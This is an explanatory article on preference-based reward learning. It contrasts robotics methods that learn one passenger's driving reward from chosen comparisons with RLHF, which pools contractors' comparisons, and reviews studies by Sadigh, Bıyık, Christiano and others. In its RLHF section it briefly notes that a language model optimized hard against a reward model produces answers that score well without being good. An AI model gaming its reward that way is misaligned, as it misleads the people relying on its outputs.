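# Learning One User's Reward Versus Pooling Many Labelers' Preferences

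## How comparisons become a reward, for one person or for many

Preference-based reward learning methods teach a machine what people want by having them choose between examples. A person compares two robot behaviors, or two chatbot answers, and picks the better one. A program turns many such choices into a scoring rule, and engineers then train or steer the machine toward high scores. Robotics researchers and AI companies both do this with nearly the same mathematics, but they ask different people, for different reasons.

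Suppose a passenger wants her autonomous car to drive in a way she finds comfortable. She watches two simulated merges onto a highway. In the first, the car quickly enters a small gap ahead of a truck, and in the second it slows and waits for a wider one. She prefers the second. A few dozen such answers may be enough to estimate how she trades speed against distance from other vehicles, and other passengers' preferences don't affect the estimate.

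Now suppose a contractor works for a company that builds a chatbot. He reads a stranger's request and two possible answers, then marks the better answer. The company combines his choice with thousands from his colleagues and uses them all to train one chatbot for people none of the contractors has met. The company asks him in order to learn which answer is better, and has little interest in his personal taste.

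A *comparison*, or query, is a question about which of two behaviors or texts a person prefers. A *reward function* is a rule that assigns each behavior or text a number, with higher numbers for those more preferred. When the rule is learned from data, usually as a neural network, researchers call it a *reward model*. The passenger is a *user*, the person the machine serves. The contractor is a *labeler*, a person paid to answer comparisons for a system that others will use.

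*Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) gives the usual reason for asking people to compare behaviors rather than asking them for numbers directly. People cannot reliably put a value on a robot's action, and they often have trouble demonstrating the right behavior on a robot with more than a few degrees of freedom. Choosing between two finished behaviors is easier.

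### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from choices to numbers, one needs an assumption about how a person's answers depend on the rewards. Almost everyone in this field uses the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two options, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When two options have equal rewards, each has a 50 percent chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward option about a 73 percent chance, a gap of 2 about 88 percent, and a gap of 3 about 95 percent. Each additional point multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so the gap is the natural logarithm of the odds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

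Only differences between rewards enter the Bradley-Terry formula, so adding ten points to every reward changes none of its predictions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper on the InstructGPT models, sets the zero point by shifting the scores so that answers written by labelers average zero. Doubling every reward would not change the choices of a person who never made mistakes, but under the formula it makes the predicted choices more consistent. A large gap between rewards can therefore mean that a person cares a great deal or that they answer carefully. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022), a Stanford dissertation, represents how carefully a person answers with a separate "rationality coefficient" that multiplies the rewards. Comparisons alone cannot separate this coefficient from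 the size of the rewards, because doubling the coefficient and halving the rewards leaves the predictions unchanged.

The model is convenient but wrong in some known ways. It places all options on a single scale, so if A leads B by one point and B leads C by one point, A must lead C by two. It therefore cannot represent someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The formula also implies that the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the gap between options grows, but a tired person can press the wrong button even on an easy question. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10 percent chance that the person answers at random, which keeps every predicted probability between 5 and 95 percent.

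The standard reading of a near 50–50 split is that the two options are about equally good. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) argues that the split may equally mean that people did not look closely enough to see the difference, and that labels alone do not show which explanation is right. If so, collecting more labels does not help unless people also look more closely. This seems most worrying when one option contains a well-hidden danger, because the even split would then conceal the most important difference.

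### Two forms of reward

The Bradley-Terry model does not specify how rewards are computed. In robotics, the reward is usually a weighted sum. An engineer writes down a few *features*, which are measured properties of a behavior. Bıyık's examples for driving are average speed and the smallest distance to another car. Each feature is multiplied by a *weight*, which expresses how much a person cares about it, and the results are added to give the reward.

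The two merges from the passenger's screen have both features on a scale from 0 to 1. The quick merge has speed 0.9 and distance 0.2, and the patient one has speed 0.4 and distance 0.7. A passenger with weight 1 on speed and weight 3 on distance gives the quick merge a reward of 1.5 and the patient merge 2.5. The gap is 1, so she picks the patient merge about 73 percent of the time. Another passenger, with weight 3 on speed and weight 1 on distance, gives them 2.9 and 1.9 and picks the quick merge just as often. The features are the same for both passengers, so the software only has to learn two weights for each. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, state the assumption that the features are given in advance and the robot "must simply learn the human's weights". Under this assumption, a passenger who dislikes hard braking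 cannot express that if the engineer left braking off the list.

A neural network removes the need for the list of hand-made features. Christiano and colleagues used networks that took in the recent frames of a video game and produced a reward. Ouyang and colleagues' reward model for InstructGPT takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Such a network can pick up on properties that nobody thought to write down, or could have written down, such as whether an explanation is clear. It also has many more parameters to fit. The InstructGPT reward model had six billion, compared with the two weights in the driving example.

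### Fitting the reward to the answers

The standard way to find the parameters, whether there are two or six billion, is *maximum likelihood*, which means choosing the values that make the answers people gave as probable as possible. If there is only one pair, and 73 of 100 answers favor A, the likelihood is highest when the formula predicts 73 percent, which means a gap of almost exactly 1. With many pairs and shared parameters, the values can't be found this directly, so a computer adjusts them step by step to reduce a penalty. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. It is 0.31 if the model put the chosen option one point ahead, 0.69 if it rated the two options equal, and 1.31 if it put the rejected option one point ahead. Confident mistakes get the largest penalties, so they change the parameters most.

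If every answer about a pair favors A, a larger gap between the two rewards always fits better, so maximum likelihood would increase the gap without limit. To prevent this, Bıyık and Sadigh limit the norm of the weight vector to 1. Christiano and colleagues penalize large parameters in their network. They also let people call two clips equally good, which counts as half a vote for each, and discard the question when a person cannot compare the clips.

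Robotics researchers often keep a whole probability distribution over the possible weights. Suppose the software knows only that the passenger is one of the two described above, with equal probability. If she picks the patient merge, Bayes' rule raises the probability that she is the one who values distance from 50 to 73 percent. A second answer that supports this equally strongly raises it to 88 percent. Because the distribution records what the software still does not know about her, it allows *active query selection*, which means choosing the next comparison by how much its answer is expected to reveal. The calculation quickly becomes hard as the number of parameters grows. Bıyık gives this as the reason most of his dissertation uses simple forms of reward, although in principle the reward could be a neural network.

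### Why a comparison carries at most one bit

A comparison has two possible answers, so it gives at most one bit of information, enough to halve the remaining possibilities. Therefore, k comparisons can distinguish at most 2 to the power k possibilities. Ten objects can be ranked in 3,628,800 different orders, so no method can always recover a person's full ranking of ten arbitrary objects with fewer than 22 comparisons. Structure among the objects reduces the number of comparisons needed. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (2011) treats objects as points in a space of d dimensions, which leaves far fewer possible rankings, and derives a minimum that grows in proportion to d times the logarithm of the number of objects. The same reasoning applies to learning weights: five weights, each known to one part in ten, have 100,000 possible combinations, or about 17 bits.

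Real answers provide less than a full bit of information because people are unsure themselves. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) defines the expected information from a question as the robot's uncertainty about the person's answer minus the person's own uncertainty when answering. In the example with two possible passengers, the software's uncertainty is a full bit. But either passenger would follow her own weights only 73 percent of the time, which amounts to 0.84 bits of uncertainty, so the answer provides 0.16 bits. At that rate, the 17 bits for five weights would take roughly a hundred questions. If the two merges had differed by three points for each passenger, the answer would have provided about 0.72 bits.

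In an example from Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, a car has information only that its passenger's preferred merging speed is between 20 and 30 miles per hour. Asking whether she would rather merge at 24.9 or 25.1 would split that range in half if she could answer accurately. But a person cannot feel so small a difference, so her answer is close to a coin flip and provides almost no information. Asking about 22 and 28 splits the range at the same point, and she can feel the difference between those speeds.

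### From a reward to a trained system

Once a robot has a passenger's weights, planning software can search for the trajectory with the highest reward. Language models need a longer procedure, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it in three steps. Engineers first train a language model until it can follow a user's questions. They then collect people's preferences between outputs and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the language model answers a large number of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. No labeler reads these answers, so the last step can cover more of them than people could rate. But the reward model only approximates people's preferences, and optimizing hard enough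 against it will produce answers that score well without being good. Ouyang and colleagues therefore added a penalty for drifting too far from the model trained in the first step. RLHF is now one of several stages in training a language model, alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result.

### Two goals

Learning one user's reward means finding the weights of the reward function under which the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that user's answers. Other people's answers help only to the extent that those people resemble the user. The proper test is whether the user likes what the machine then does.

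Pooling aims to find a single score that serves everyone. It combines all the labelers' comparisons and fits a *pooled reward model* to them as if one person had given every answer. The formula has no term for who answered. This treats labelers like thermometers in one room, each a little off, whose combined reading should be more accurate than any single one. The approach makes sense if labelers share the same preferences, but when they want different things, the fit treats their disagreement as noise.

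The robotics paper *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) draws the same distinction. It describes related work on Atari games as learning a "(collective) reward function" and its own work as learning "personalized reward functions for each user".

The probability in the formula means something different when the goal changes from learning one person's reward to pooling many people's preferences. For the passenger, 73 percent describes her inconsistency. If she were shown the same two merges a hundred times, with no memory of her earlier answers, she would choose the patient one about 73 times. In a pool of labelers, the same figure could arise because everyone wavers in this way, or because 73 people in a hundred firmly prefer A and the other 27 firmly prefer B. Maximum likelihood gives a reward gap of 1 in both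 cases.

A labeler also answers a different question than the passenger does. Ouyang and colleagues asked their labelers, a team of about 40 contractors, to infer what the writer of each prompt had intended, so each comparison is partly a guess about a stranger's preference. The paper acknowledges that the guess can be wrong, since the labelers "are not the users who generated the prompts". It describes the trained model as aligned to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly its labelers and researchers, and does not claim that the model is aligned to broader human values.

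Either a neural network or a weighted sum can be fitted to one person's answers or to a crowd's, though one person would have to give enough answers to fit a network. Bıyık and Sadigh, whose method prepares questions in batches, point out that many people can answer the questions in parallel if the aim is not to collect personalized data. The algorithm stays the same, but the weights it returns then describe the group.

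## 2011 to 2021: Learning one driver's preferences from chosen questions

Early work in robotics used comparisons to learn a *policy*, a rule that gives the machine's action in every situation. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag published *Preference-Based Policy Learning* in 2011 and added active query selection in *APRIL* in 2012. Also in 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli proposed a Bayesian method that infers a policy from a person's comparisons of trajectories. Most later work on cars learned a reward function instead. Katz, Maleki and colleagues note in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) that a reward function usually has fewer parameters than a policy and so is easier to interpret. With four driving features, a reward is four numbers, and an engineer can see from them whether a passenger cares more about speed or distance.

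Cars were a common test case in these years, before researchers applied the same methods to exoskeletons and other assistive robots. Driving suits the problem because there are many safe ways to get from one place to another, and people disagree about which are pleasant.

### Why not copy the driver?

Imitating recordings of someone's driving is one way to teach a car their style, but it assumes they want the car to drive the way they do. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017) tested this assumption with 15 students. Each student first drove a 9.6-mile simulated track with a steering wheel and pedals. In a later session, they rode as passengers while the simulator drove four stretches of road in four styles: their own, an aggressive one, a defensive one, and another participant's.

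The researchers did not tell participants that one of the driving styles was their own. Some people in a pilot study had recognized their own driving from its jitter, so the researchers smoothed the recordings, changed the scenery and shuffled the order. They also scored every drive for defensiveness, using measures such as the gap to the car ahead and the speed in turns.

On average, the students preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own. They wanted the car to drive the way they thought they drove. On each stretch, 80 to 93 percent of them chose the style they believed was closest to their own, but 46 to 67 percent were wrong about which style that was. The defensiveness of their preferred style correlated strongly with that of the style they thought was theirs (0.86), but the correlation between the style they thought was theirs and their actual style was much weaker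 (0.40).

The main finding is somewhat stronger than the data support. Nine of the 15 students preferred a different style on at least one stretch, but six never did. Only two of the four stretches showed a significant difference when analyzed separately. On another stretch, the average preference was more aggressive than the students' own driving, because several of them had kept larger gaps than the "defensive" car. Most participants were between 18 and 24, and the simulator did not move, so they could not feel hard braking.

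The argument against copying a person's driving holds even if the effect is small. Some people want to be driven differently from how they drive, and recordings of their driving can't show which people these are. A comparison avoids this problem because the passenger judges the ride itself.

The gap between preferred and actual style also varied between stretches of road. Basu and colleagues take this as a sign that preferences depend on context. They may be right, but people's weights need not differ from place to place, since the same weights can make a different driving style best when the traffic changes.

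### Choosing the question that removes the most

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, introduced the method on which much of the later driving work builds. It assumes a linear reward, w · φ, where φ lists a trajectory's features and w lists the passenger's weights. When she compares trajectories A and B, only the difference between their features matters:

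ψ = φ(A) − φ(B)

If w · ψ is positive, A has the higher reward and she should usually pick it. Researchers call the software's probability distribution over the possible weights its *belief*. Before the first question, the belief typically treats all weight vectors of length at most 1 as equally likely. After each answer, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of every w by the chance that a person with those weights would have given that answer:

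p(w | answer) ∝ p(answer | w) × p(w)

The resulting distribution has no simple formula, so Bıyık and Sadigh, who reuse the method, represent it by a random sample of 1,000 weight vectors. To draw the sample faster, they replace the Bradley-Terry curve with a simpler one. A weight vector that scores the chosen trajectory higher keeps its full probability. If it scores the rejected trajectory higher, its probability falls as the gap grows, to 37 percent of its previous value at one point and 5 percent at three points.

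The next step is to choose a question. Imagine the belief as 100 equally likely weight vectors, and suppose that people never make mistakes. For some question, 90 of the vectors predict the answer A and 10 predict B. An answer of A would rule out only 10 vectors, while B would rule out 90. The method counts the worse case, which is 10. A question that splits the vectors 50–50 rules out 50 whatever the answer, so it is the better choice. With mistakes, answers shrink probabilities without deleting vectors, and the method picks the pair of trajectories that maximizes

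min( E[1 − p(A | w)], E[1 − p(B | w)] )

where E is the average over the current belief. The name for this is *volume removal*, and "volume" means total probability before the software rescales it to sum to 1.

Sadigh and colleagues' method constructs candidate questions by searching over the starting positions, the other car's movements, and two sequences of controls for the passenger's own car, rather than drawing them from a fixed list of clips. Every question it produces therefore obeys the physics of the simulator. In simulation, the method reached the desired reward faster than methods that did not choose their questions or did not construct new ones.

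Picking the best next question each time is a greedy strategy, which can miss a better sequence. Finding the best sequence is computationally intractable in general. But volume removal is *submodular*, as Bıyık notes, which means roughly that a question removes less volume the more questions have come before it. Greedy selection therefore removes at least a fraction 1 − ε of the volume that the best possible strategy would remove, if it can ask ln(1/ε) times as many questions. To guarantee 95 percent, it needs about three times as many. However, the guarantee covers only volume removal, which turned out to be an imperfect substitute for learning.

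### Five questions or sixty-two

An example with two features shows how much the choice of questions can matter. Suppose a passenger likes both speed and distance from other cars, and never makes a mistake in her answers. Only the ratio of her two weights affects her answers, so we can draw the weights as an arrow pointing somewhere between 0 degrees (she cares only about speed) and 90 degrees (she cares only about distance). Her true weights are 1 on speed and 3 on distance, which puts the arrow at 71.6 degrees.

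Each comparison offers her more speed in exchange for less distance. If the faster option gains 0.5 on the speed scale and loses 0.5 on the distance scale, a person at 45 degrees values the two options equally, and anyone above 45 degrees prefers the slower one. She picks the slower option, so the software discards all angles below 45 degrees and looks for a question that cuts the remaining range in half.

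| Question | Speed gained / distance lost | Her choice | Range left (degrees) | Chance of this choice under Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 / 0.50 | slower | 45.0 to 90.0 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.60 / 0.25 | slower | 67.5 to 90.0 | 54% |
| 3 | 0.75 / 0.15 | faster | 67.5 to 78.8 | 57% |
| 4 | 0.66 / 0.20 | faster | 67.5 to 73.1 | 51% |
| 5 | 0.56 / 0.20 | slower | 70.3 to 73.1 | 51% |

After five questions the range is 2.8 degrees wide. Her answers show that she weights distance between 2.8 and 3.3 times as heavily as speed.

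Suppose instead that the cuts fall uniformly at random across the 90 degrees, and that her arrow is equally likely to point anywhere in that range. After n questions, the n cuts and her arrow divide the range into n + 2 gaps with an average width of 90/(n + 2) degrees. Her arrow could still lie anywhere in the two gaps on either side of it, which together average 180/(n + 2) degrees. Five random questions therefore leave about 26 degrees on average, and narrowing that to 2.8 degrees takes 62 questions.

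The difference grows with the precision required. Halving the range again, to 1.4 degrees, takes one more chosen question but raises the number of random questions needed from 62 to 126. Most random cuts fall in parts of the range that earlier answers have already excluded, so the software could have predicted her answers.

### What mistakes do to the count

The last column of the table shows what happens if the same passenger makes mistakes as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. As the range narrows around her true weights, each new question offers a trade she finds almost even. The options in her fourth question differ in reward by only 0.06, so her answer is hardly better than a coin flip. She has about a 6 percent chance of giving all five answers in the table.

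Strict halving also can't recover from a wrong answer. If she mistakenly picks the faster option on the first question, the software permanently discards every weight above 45 degrees, including the true one. The Bayesian update only makes those weights less likely, so later answers can correct the mistake, but it needs more answers to become equally sure. If the software repeated the first question and took the majority answer, and her answers were independent, it would need about 11 answers to get that one cut right 95 percent of the time.

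Noise of this kind removes the large advantage of halving. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the error eventually shrinks only with the square root of the number of answers, however well the software chooses the questions, so cutting the error in half takes four times as many answers. With this passenger's weights and these feature scales, reaching a standard error of 2.8 degrees would take roughly 150 questions, even if they were the best possible ones. Good choices still help, because a badly chosen question can provide almost no information, but the reduction from 62 questions to five applies only to a person who never errs.

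Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, estimated how noisy people's answers are in a small pilot study about driving. They fitted a rationality coefficient, which is higher when people choose the better option more reliably. It averaged 1.6 for ordinary comparisons, which means a person picks the better of two options 69 percent of the time when the options differ in reward by 0.5. When people also named the feature that mattered to them, the coefficient was 5.65, which corresponds to 94 percent for the same difference.

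The paper suggests that this large, unexpected difference came mostly from the questions rather than the people. For the second version, the software chose questions whose trajectories differed in only a few features, and these may have been easier to compare. If so, the number of mistakes a person makes depends partly on the questions.

### Questions that people can answer

Volume removal ignores whether a question is easy. Worse, *Asking Easy Questions* showed in 2019 that it gives the best possible score to a question that shows the same trajectory twice. When the options are identical, every weight vector gives each answer a 50 percent chance, so either answer halves the probability of every vector. This removes half of the volume, the most that any two-way question can guarantee. But because all the probabilities shrink by the same factor, rescaling them restores the original belief.

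In practice the software usually showed two different trajectories, because the search space has many local peaks and the optimizer tended to stop at one of them before it found the useless global optimum. The paper concludes that volume removal works well because of this difficulty, which would mean that a better optimizer could have made the method worse.

Information gain fixes the flaw by subtracting the person's own uncertainty about the answer from the software's. For two identical trajectories, the result is one bit minus one bit, or zero, the lowest possible score. The score is close to one bit when a question splits the weight vectors evenly and a person with any of those vectors would answer it confidently. Volume removal scores these two questions equally. Information gain takes about as much computation as volume removal. The guarantee for greedy selection also carries over, and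 it now applies to information, which is what the questions are meant to gather.

The researchers first compared the two criteria on simulated people with 100 randomly drawn reward functions, in four tasks that included driving and tossing an object into a basket. Learning was faster with information gain in all four tasks. The simulated people also gave significantly fewer wrong answers to questions chosen by information gain than to those chosen by volume removal, especially early on, but only slightly fewer than to random questions.

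They then recruited 15 people for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for a physical robot arm. Each person answered 30 questions per task, 15 from each method, in random order and without knowing which method produced which question. People rated the information-gain questions as easier in every task. In driving and tossing, they were also significantly less likely to say they couldn't tell the options apart. At the end, they watched one trajectory optimized for each set of learned weights and significantly preferred the one from information gain.

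Before the first question, the researchers asked participants to rank the features, described in plain language, so that they would keep to the same preferences throughout. This probably made their answers more consistent than ordinary users' would be. It should have helped both methods, so it does not undermine the comparison between them, but 15 questions may reveal less about a person who has never thought about what she wants from a car.

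Another remedy is to let people say that two options are about equal. *Asking Easy Questions* models this with a smallest difference that a person can perceive. At the setting used in the experiments, the modeled person answers "about equal" 46 percent of the time when two options have identical rewards, and 10 percent of the time when the rewards differ by three points. Identical trajectories are then no longer the best volume-removal question, because the likely answer removes less volume than an answer to a good question would. Bıyık and colleagues found that this option greatly improved volume removal, but information gain still converged faster.

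The same framework also provides a rule for when to stop asking questions. Each question carries a penalty, in bits, for the person's time, and the software should stop once no question is expected to yield more information than its penalty. If every penalty is 0.1 bits, it stops when the best remaining question is expected to yield less than that. Someone still has to decide how many bits a minute of a passenger's time is worth, because the theory doesn't determine this. The researchers tuned the penalty on 100 simulated users before testing it on 100 others.

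### The wait between questions

Choosing a good question takes computing time, and the passenger has to wait for it. In the driving task, Bıyık and Sadigh measured an average of 79 seconds to construct one volume-removal question. At that rate, 70 questions would take about an hour and a half. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) reports that participants in the earlier study by Palan, Landolfi and colleagues had raised concerns about the speed.

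Bıyık and Sadigh's solution was to prepare ten questions at once, which brought the time per question down to about 5.5 seconds. The same 70 questions then require six or seven minutes of computing. (The comparison flatters batches a little, because the batch methods picked from half a million trajectory pairs prepared in advance, while the slower method searched for new trajectories each time.)

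The drawback of choosing ten questions at once is that the software picks the tenth before it has the answers to the first nine. If it takes the ten questions with the highest scores, many will be nearly identical, since similar trajectories get similar scores. Ten answers may then reveal little more than one. The software can't examine every possible set, because there are about 2 × 10¹⁶ ways to pick ten questions from 200.

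The best method in that study, *successive elimination*, starts with the 200 highest-scoring questions. It repeatedly finds the two most similar questions and discards the less informative one, until ten remain. This keeps the batch varied while retaining informative questions. The theoretical guarantee becomes ten times weaker, but only because the proof pessimistically assumes that nine questions in every batch provide no information.

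In a simple simulated system, choosing questions one at a time required the fewest answers, choosing them at random required the most, and choosing them in batches fell in between. In two other tasks the one-at-a-time method did poorly, apparently because its search for new trajectories got stuck. The 2024 paper adds a batch method that uses a probability model to favor varied sets of questions. This method beat successive elimination in four of five simulated tasks.

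The method that needs the fewest answers may therefore still take more of a person's time if it makes them wait longer.

### Studies with people

Most of the evidence above comes from simulated users, whose true weights are known. Researchers usually score the result by the cosine of the angle between the true and learned weights, so a perfect match scores 1, an error of 2.8 degrees scores 0.999, and an error of 26 degrees scores 0.90. They can't compute this score for a real passenger, whose true weights are unknown, so studies with people have used other measures, which vary a good deal.

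| Study | People | Comparisons per person | How the researchers judged the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Asking Easy Questions* | 15 in simulation, 12 with a robot arm | 15 per method | In simulation, people chose between trajectories from the two methods |
| Basu and colleagues, on richer questions | 10 | 20 per method | People chose between trajectories from two methods, in ten new scenes |
| Bıyık and Sadigh | 10 | 150 per task | The researchers inspected the weights and the driving |
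| Katz and colleagues | 15 | 100, plus 75 for testing | The model predicted answers to the test questions |

Basu, Singhal and Dragan tried to learn more from each question by also asking the reason for the answer. After choosing between two trajectories, the participant named the feature most responsible for the choice from a list of seven, which included speed, distance to other cars and staying in the right lane. The comparison gives at most one bit of information, and naming one of seven features can give up to 2.8 more. The software used the named feature as further evidence about the weights. If two trajectories differ equally in speed and in distance, and the participant names distance, then distance probably has the larger weight.

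Each participant answered 20 ordinary questions and 20 richer ones, and the researchers learned one reward from each set. In ten new scenes, participants chose the trajectory based on the richer questions 74 percent of the time. They also said they found the extra question useful and didn't mind the additional work. However, each richer question asks for two answers, so it is unclear how the methods would compare if participants spent equal time on each. The approach also requires features that a passenger can understand, so it would not work with a neural network that has learned features nobody can name.

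In simulations from the same paper, letting simulated people skip the "why" part when they were unsure improved the learning. But the learning got worse when the researchers set the question-selection software to account for possible skips, even though a more accurate model of the person should help. For one set of true weights, the probability that the software assigned to them fell from 0.016 to 0.003. The researchers suspect that volume removal, the method they used to select questions, interacts badly with the more accurate model.

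Bıyık and Sadigh's ten participants answered 150 questions in the driving task, selected in batches of ten. The reward had four features: staying in the lane, keeping up speed, heading straight, and avoiding the other car. Bıyık and Sadigh found that about 70 questions were enough for what they call safe and sensible driving. In that test, they fixed the car's speed and let the software control only the steering. The claim that one can learn a driver's reward from "tens of questions" comes from this result. It is a fair summary, but Bıyık and Sadigh judged the driving themselves, and sensible driving is an easier standard to meet than driving that suits a particular passenger.

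None of the four studies in the table had people ride both in a car with their own learned weights and in one with somebody else's, which would be the most direct test of personalization. In two of them, people chose between trajectories, but both trajectories came from their own answers. Those studies show which way of asking works better, but not whether it was necessary to ask each person separately.

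### Drivers who came out alike

Drivers' preferences may not have differed much, at least for these tasks. Sadigh and colleagues found that the participants in their study ended up with similar reward functions. According to Katz and colleagues, those rewards produced safe driving, but the best trajectories for different people were "almost indistinguishable from each other". Bıyık and Sadigh then learned very similar weights for eight of their ten participants. The other two differed mainly about collisions. One preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road, while the second regarded some collisions as near misses and accepted them to keep up speed. The weight estimates for these two people were also less certain, so even this difference is somewhat unreliable.

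If drivers' weights really are nearly identical, there is less reason to learn each person's preferences separately, as this line of research set out to do. A robotics researcher could instead pool many drivers' answers, as AI laboratories had begun to do with contractors' comparisons in the same years, and new passengers would not have to answer questions.

Katz and colleagues, following a suggestion by Sadigh and colleagues, attribute the similarity to the features. Four hand-made features may be enough to separate good driving from terrible driving but too coarse to separate one good driver from another. Almost everyone wants to stay on the road, point forward, keep moving and avoid a crash. People may weigh these goals differently and still agree on the best trajectory.

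The collision feature in their experiment cannot capture some real differences in preference. It depends on the squared distance to the other car, so it has the same value half a unit in front of that car as half a unit behind. For example, one passenger may like to get ahead of traffic while another prefers to hang back. If the lane, speed and heading are the same, both positions get the same reward whatever the weights are, so the model cannot learn this difference from any number of questions, however well chosen.

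The questions may have contributed too. Katz and colleagues show an example, chosen by information gain, in which the user must choose between a car that repeatedly runs into the other vehicle and one that leaves the road and drives backward. Such a question helps determine the relative weights of two features, but it involves situations no passenger expects and probably reveals little about the differences between reasonable driving styles. For their own study, they therefore used pairs in which each trajectory was the best for some plausible set of weights.

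A simpler explanation is that the researchers told the driving participants to aim for safe and efficient driving, as Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh report in their more detailed 2024 account of the earlier user study. In the basket-tossing task, the same people could choose which of two baskets to aim for. Their learned weights fell into four groups, and three participants preferred the nearer basket while most of the others wanted the farther one. So the method can distinguish people who want different things if the features capture the difference. The driving instruction also made the participants a bit like labelers, who judge by a goal that someone else has set.

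These explanations are compatible, and the studies can't show how much each contributed. But Katz and colleagues tested the one about features. Their 15 participants, all licensed drivers, each answered 100 chosen questions. The researchers then trained a small neural network on each person's answers to produce one more feature from the car's lane position, heading, speed and distance to the other car. They kept the four hand-made features so that the reward would stay partly readable. Finally, they checked how well the old and new rewards predicted each person's answers to 75 further questions, which were the same for everyone.

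The extra feature improved the predictions for 14 of the 15 people, by between 2 and 21 percent. The exception was the person whose answers the hand-made features had already predicted best. One participant's learned feature was highest just to the left of the other car, which the paper interprets as a wish to keep up with traffic. Adding an input that let the network distinguish closing in from pulling away revealed that this person preferred being in front of the other car to being behind it, which the original collision feature could not express.

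Adding the learned feature also made the best trajectories differ visibly between participants, and the driving remained safe for everyone except the person whose predictions had not improved. With the hand-made features alone, the best trajectory had been almost identical for everyone except one participant, who had often chosen clips of a car going backward.

This is good evidence that the four features were missing something, but weaker evidence that people differ. The network had roughly 600 parameters, and the researchers trained it on 70 answers per person, holding back the other 30 to choose among training runs. Training on so few answers can produce different networks even when the underlying preferences are the same, so some of the variety among trajectories may be accidental. Chance is a less likely explanation for the improved predictions, because they were for new questions. But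 predictions would also improve if all 15 people shared one preference that the original features left out, such as liking to be in front.

One could separate these possibilities by using each person's reward to predict the other participants' answers. If it predicted their answers as well as that person's own, the drivers would be alike in everything the model can capture, and a single reward would be enough for all of them. The data for this check existed, since all 15 participants had answered the same 75 test questions, but Katz and colleagues report only how well each reward predicts its own user's answers. For future work, they propose combining the participants' answers to learn one universal feature that would improve the predictions for everyone.

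## 2017 to 2019: Contractors stand in for a task description

In the driving studies, the people who answered the questions were also the people whose preferences the researchers wanted to learn. In June 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind separated these roles. They wanted to train systems on goals that are easy to recognize but hard to program, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. Anyone who knows what a backflip is can judge one, so researchers can hire strangers by the hour to do it.

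As in RLHF for language models, a reward model scored far more practice than anyone could watch. The agent, the program that plays the game or moves the robot, practiced using scores from the latest version of the reward model. At the same time, people compared short clips from recordings of that practice, and the software kept refitting the reward model to their answers.

### The instruction sheet

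The experiments covered eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. An author answered the questions for two of the robotics tasks, and contractors answered the rest. The contractors were given one or two sentences of guidance per task. For a hopping robot, they were to prefer the clip in which its center moved to the right, and to break ties by how high the center was. In Space Invaders, shooting enemy ships was good and getting shot was very bad. The general rule was to pick the clip "in which better things happen". Contractors were also asked to play each Atari game for five minutes before judging it.

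Each clip lasted one to two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer. The researchers collected 700 human comparisons for each simulated robot, which took about an hour of work or less, and 5,500 for each Atari game, which took about five hours.

Contractors' answers put a goal that somebody else wrote down into a form that a reward model can use. The instruction sheet has no questions about what the contractors themselves would like. The racing game Enduro has two sets of instructions. In the normal version, contractors should favor passing as many cars as possible, and in "even mode" they should favor staying level with the other cars. A conscientious contractor who switched sheets would have to reverse many of her answers.

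The authors themselves taught the new behaviors the paper became known for. They gave 900 answers in less than an hour to teach the backflip, 800 to make a two-legged robot run on one leg, and about 1,300 to keep a car level with the traffic in Enduro. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post that accompanied the paper, adds that writing a backflip reward by hand took two hours and produced a less elegant flip. In these demonstrations, as in the robotics work, the people answering knew exactly what they wanted, so the results are weaker evidence that contractors could teach a new behavior from a written description.

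### One right answer

Atari games have scores and the robotics tasks have reward functions. Christiano and colleagues hid both from the agent, even blacking out the score on the screen, and then used them to grade what it had learned. They also repeated the experiments with a *synthetic oracle*, a program that always prefers the clip with the higher true reward. In this setup, every question has one right answer, so when two contractors disagree about a pair of clips, at least one of their answers counts as an error.

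On the robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. The contractors' answers ranged from half as efficient as the oracle's to equally efficient, depending on the task. Results on Atari were more mixed. In most games, the contractors' answers worked about as well as or slightly worse than the same number of oracle answers, and often about as well as 40 percent fewer oracle answers.

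The paper gives three possible reasons for the shortfall: contractors made mistakes, different contractors labeled the same run inconsistently, and they worked at an uneven pace, so too many labels came from a few stages of training. It says a better system for outsourcing labels might fix the last two. The experiments don't show how much each of the three mattered, and the human results come from a single run per task.

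Treating disagreement as contractor error is sensible for Pong, because the game has rules that a contractor can misjudge, but less so for driving style, where contractors may prefer different things.

Departing from the official reward sometimes helped, even in games. Contractors judging a four-legged robot were told to prioritize standing upright, and their labels trained it significantly better than the oracle's did. In Enduro, contractors rewarded any progress toward passing a car, although the game gives points only for completed passes. The resulting agent outscored one trained on the real score with a similar algorithm.

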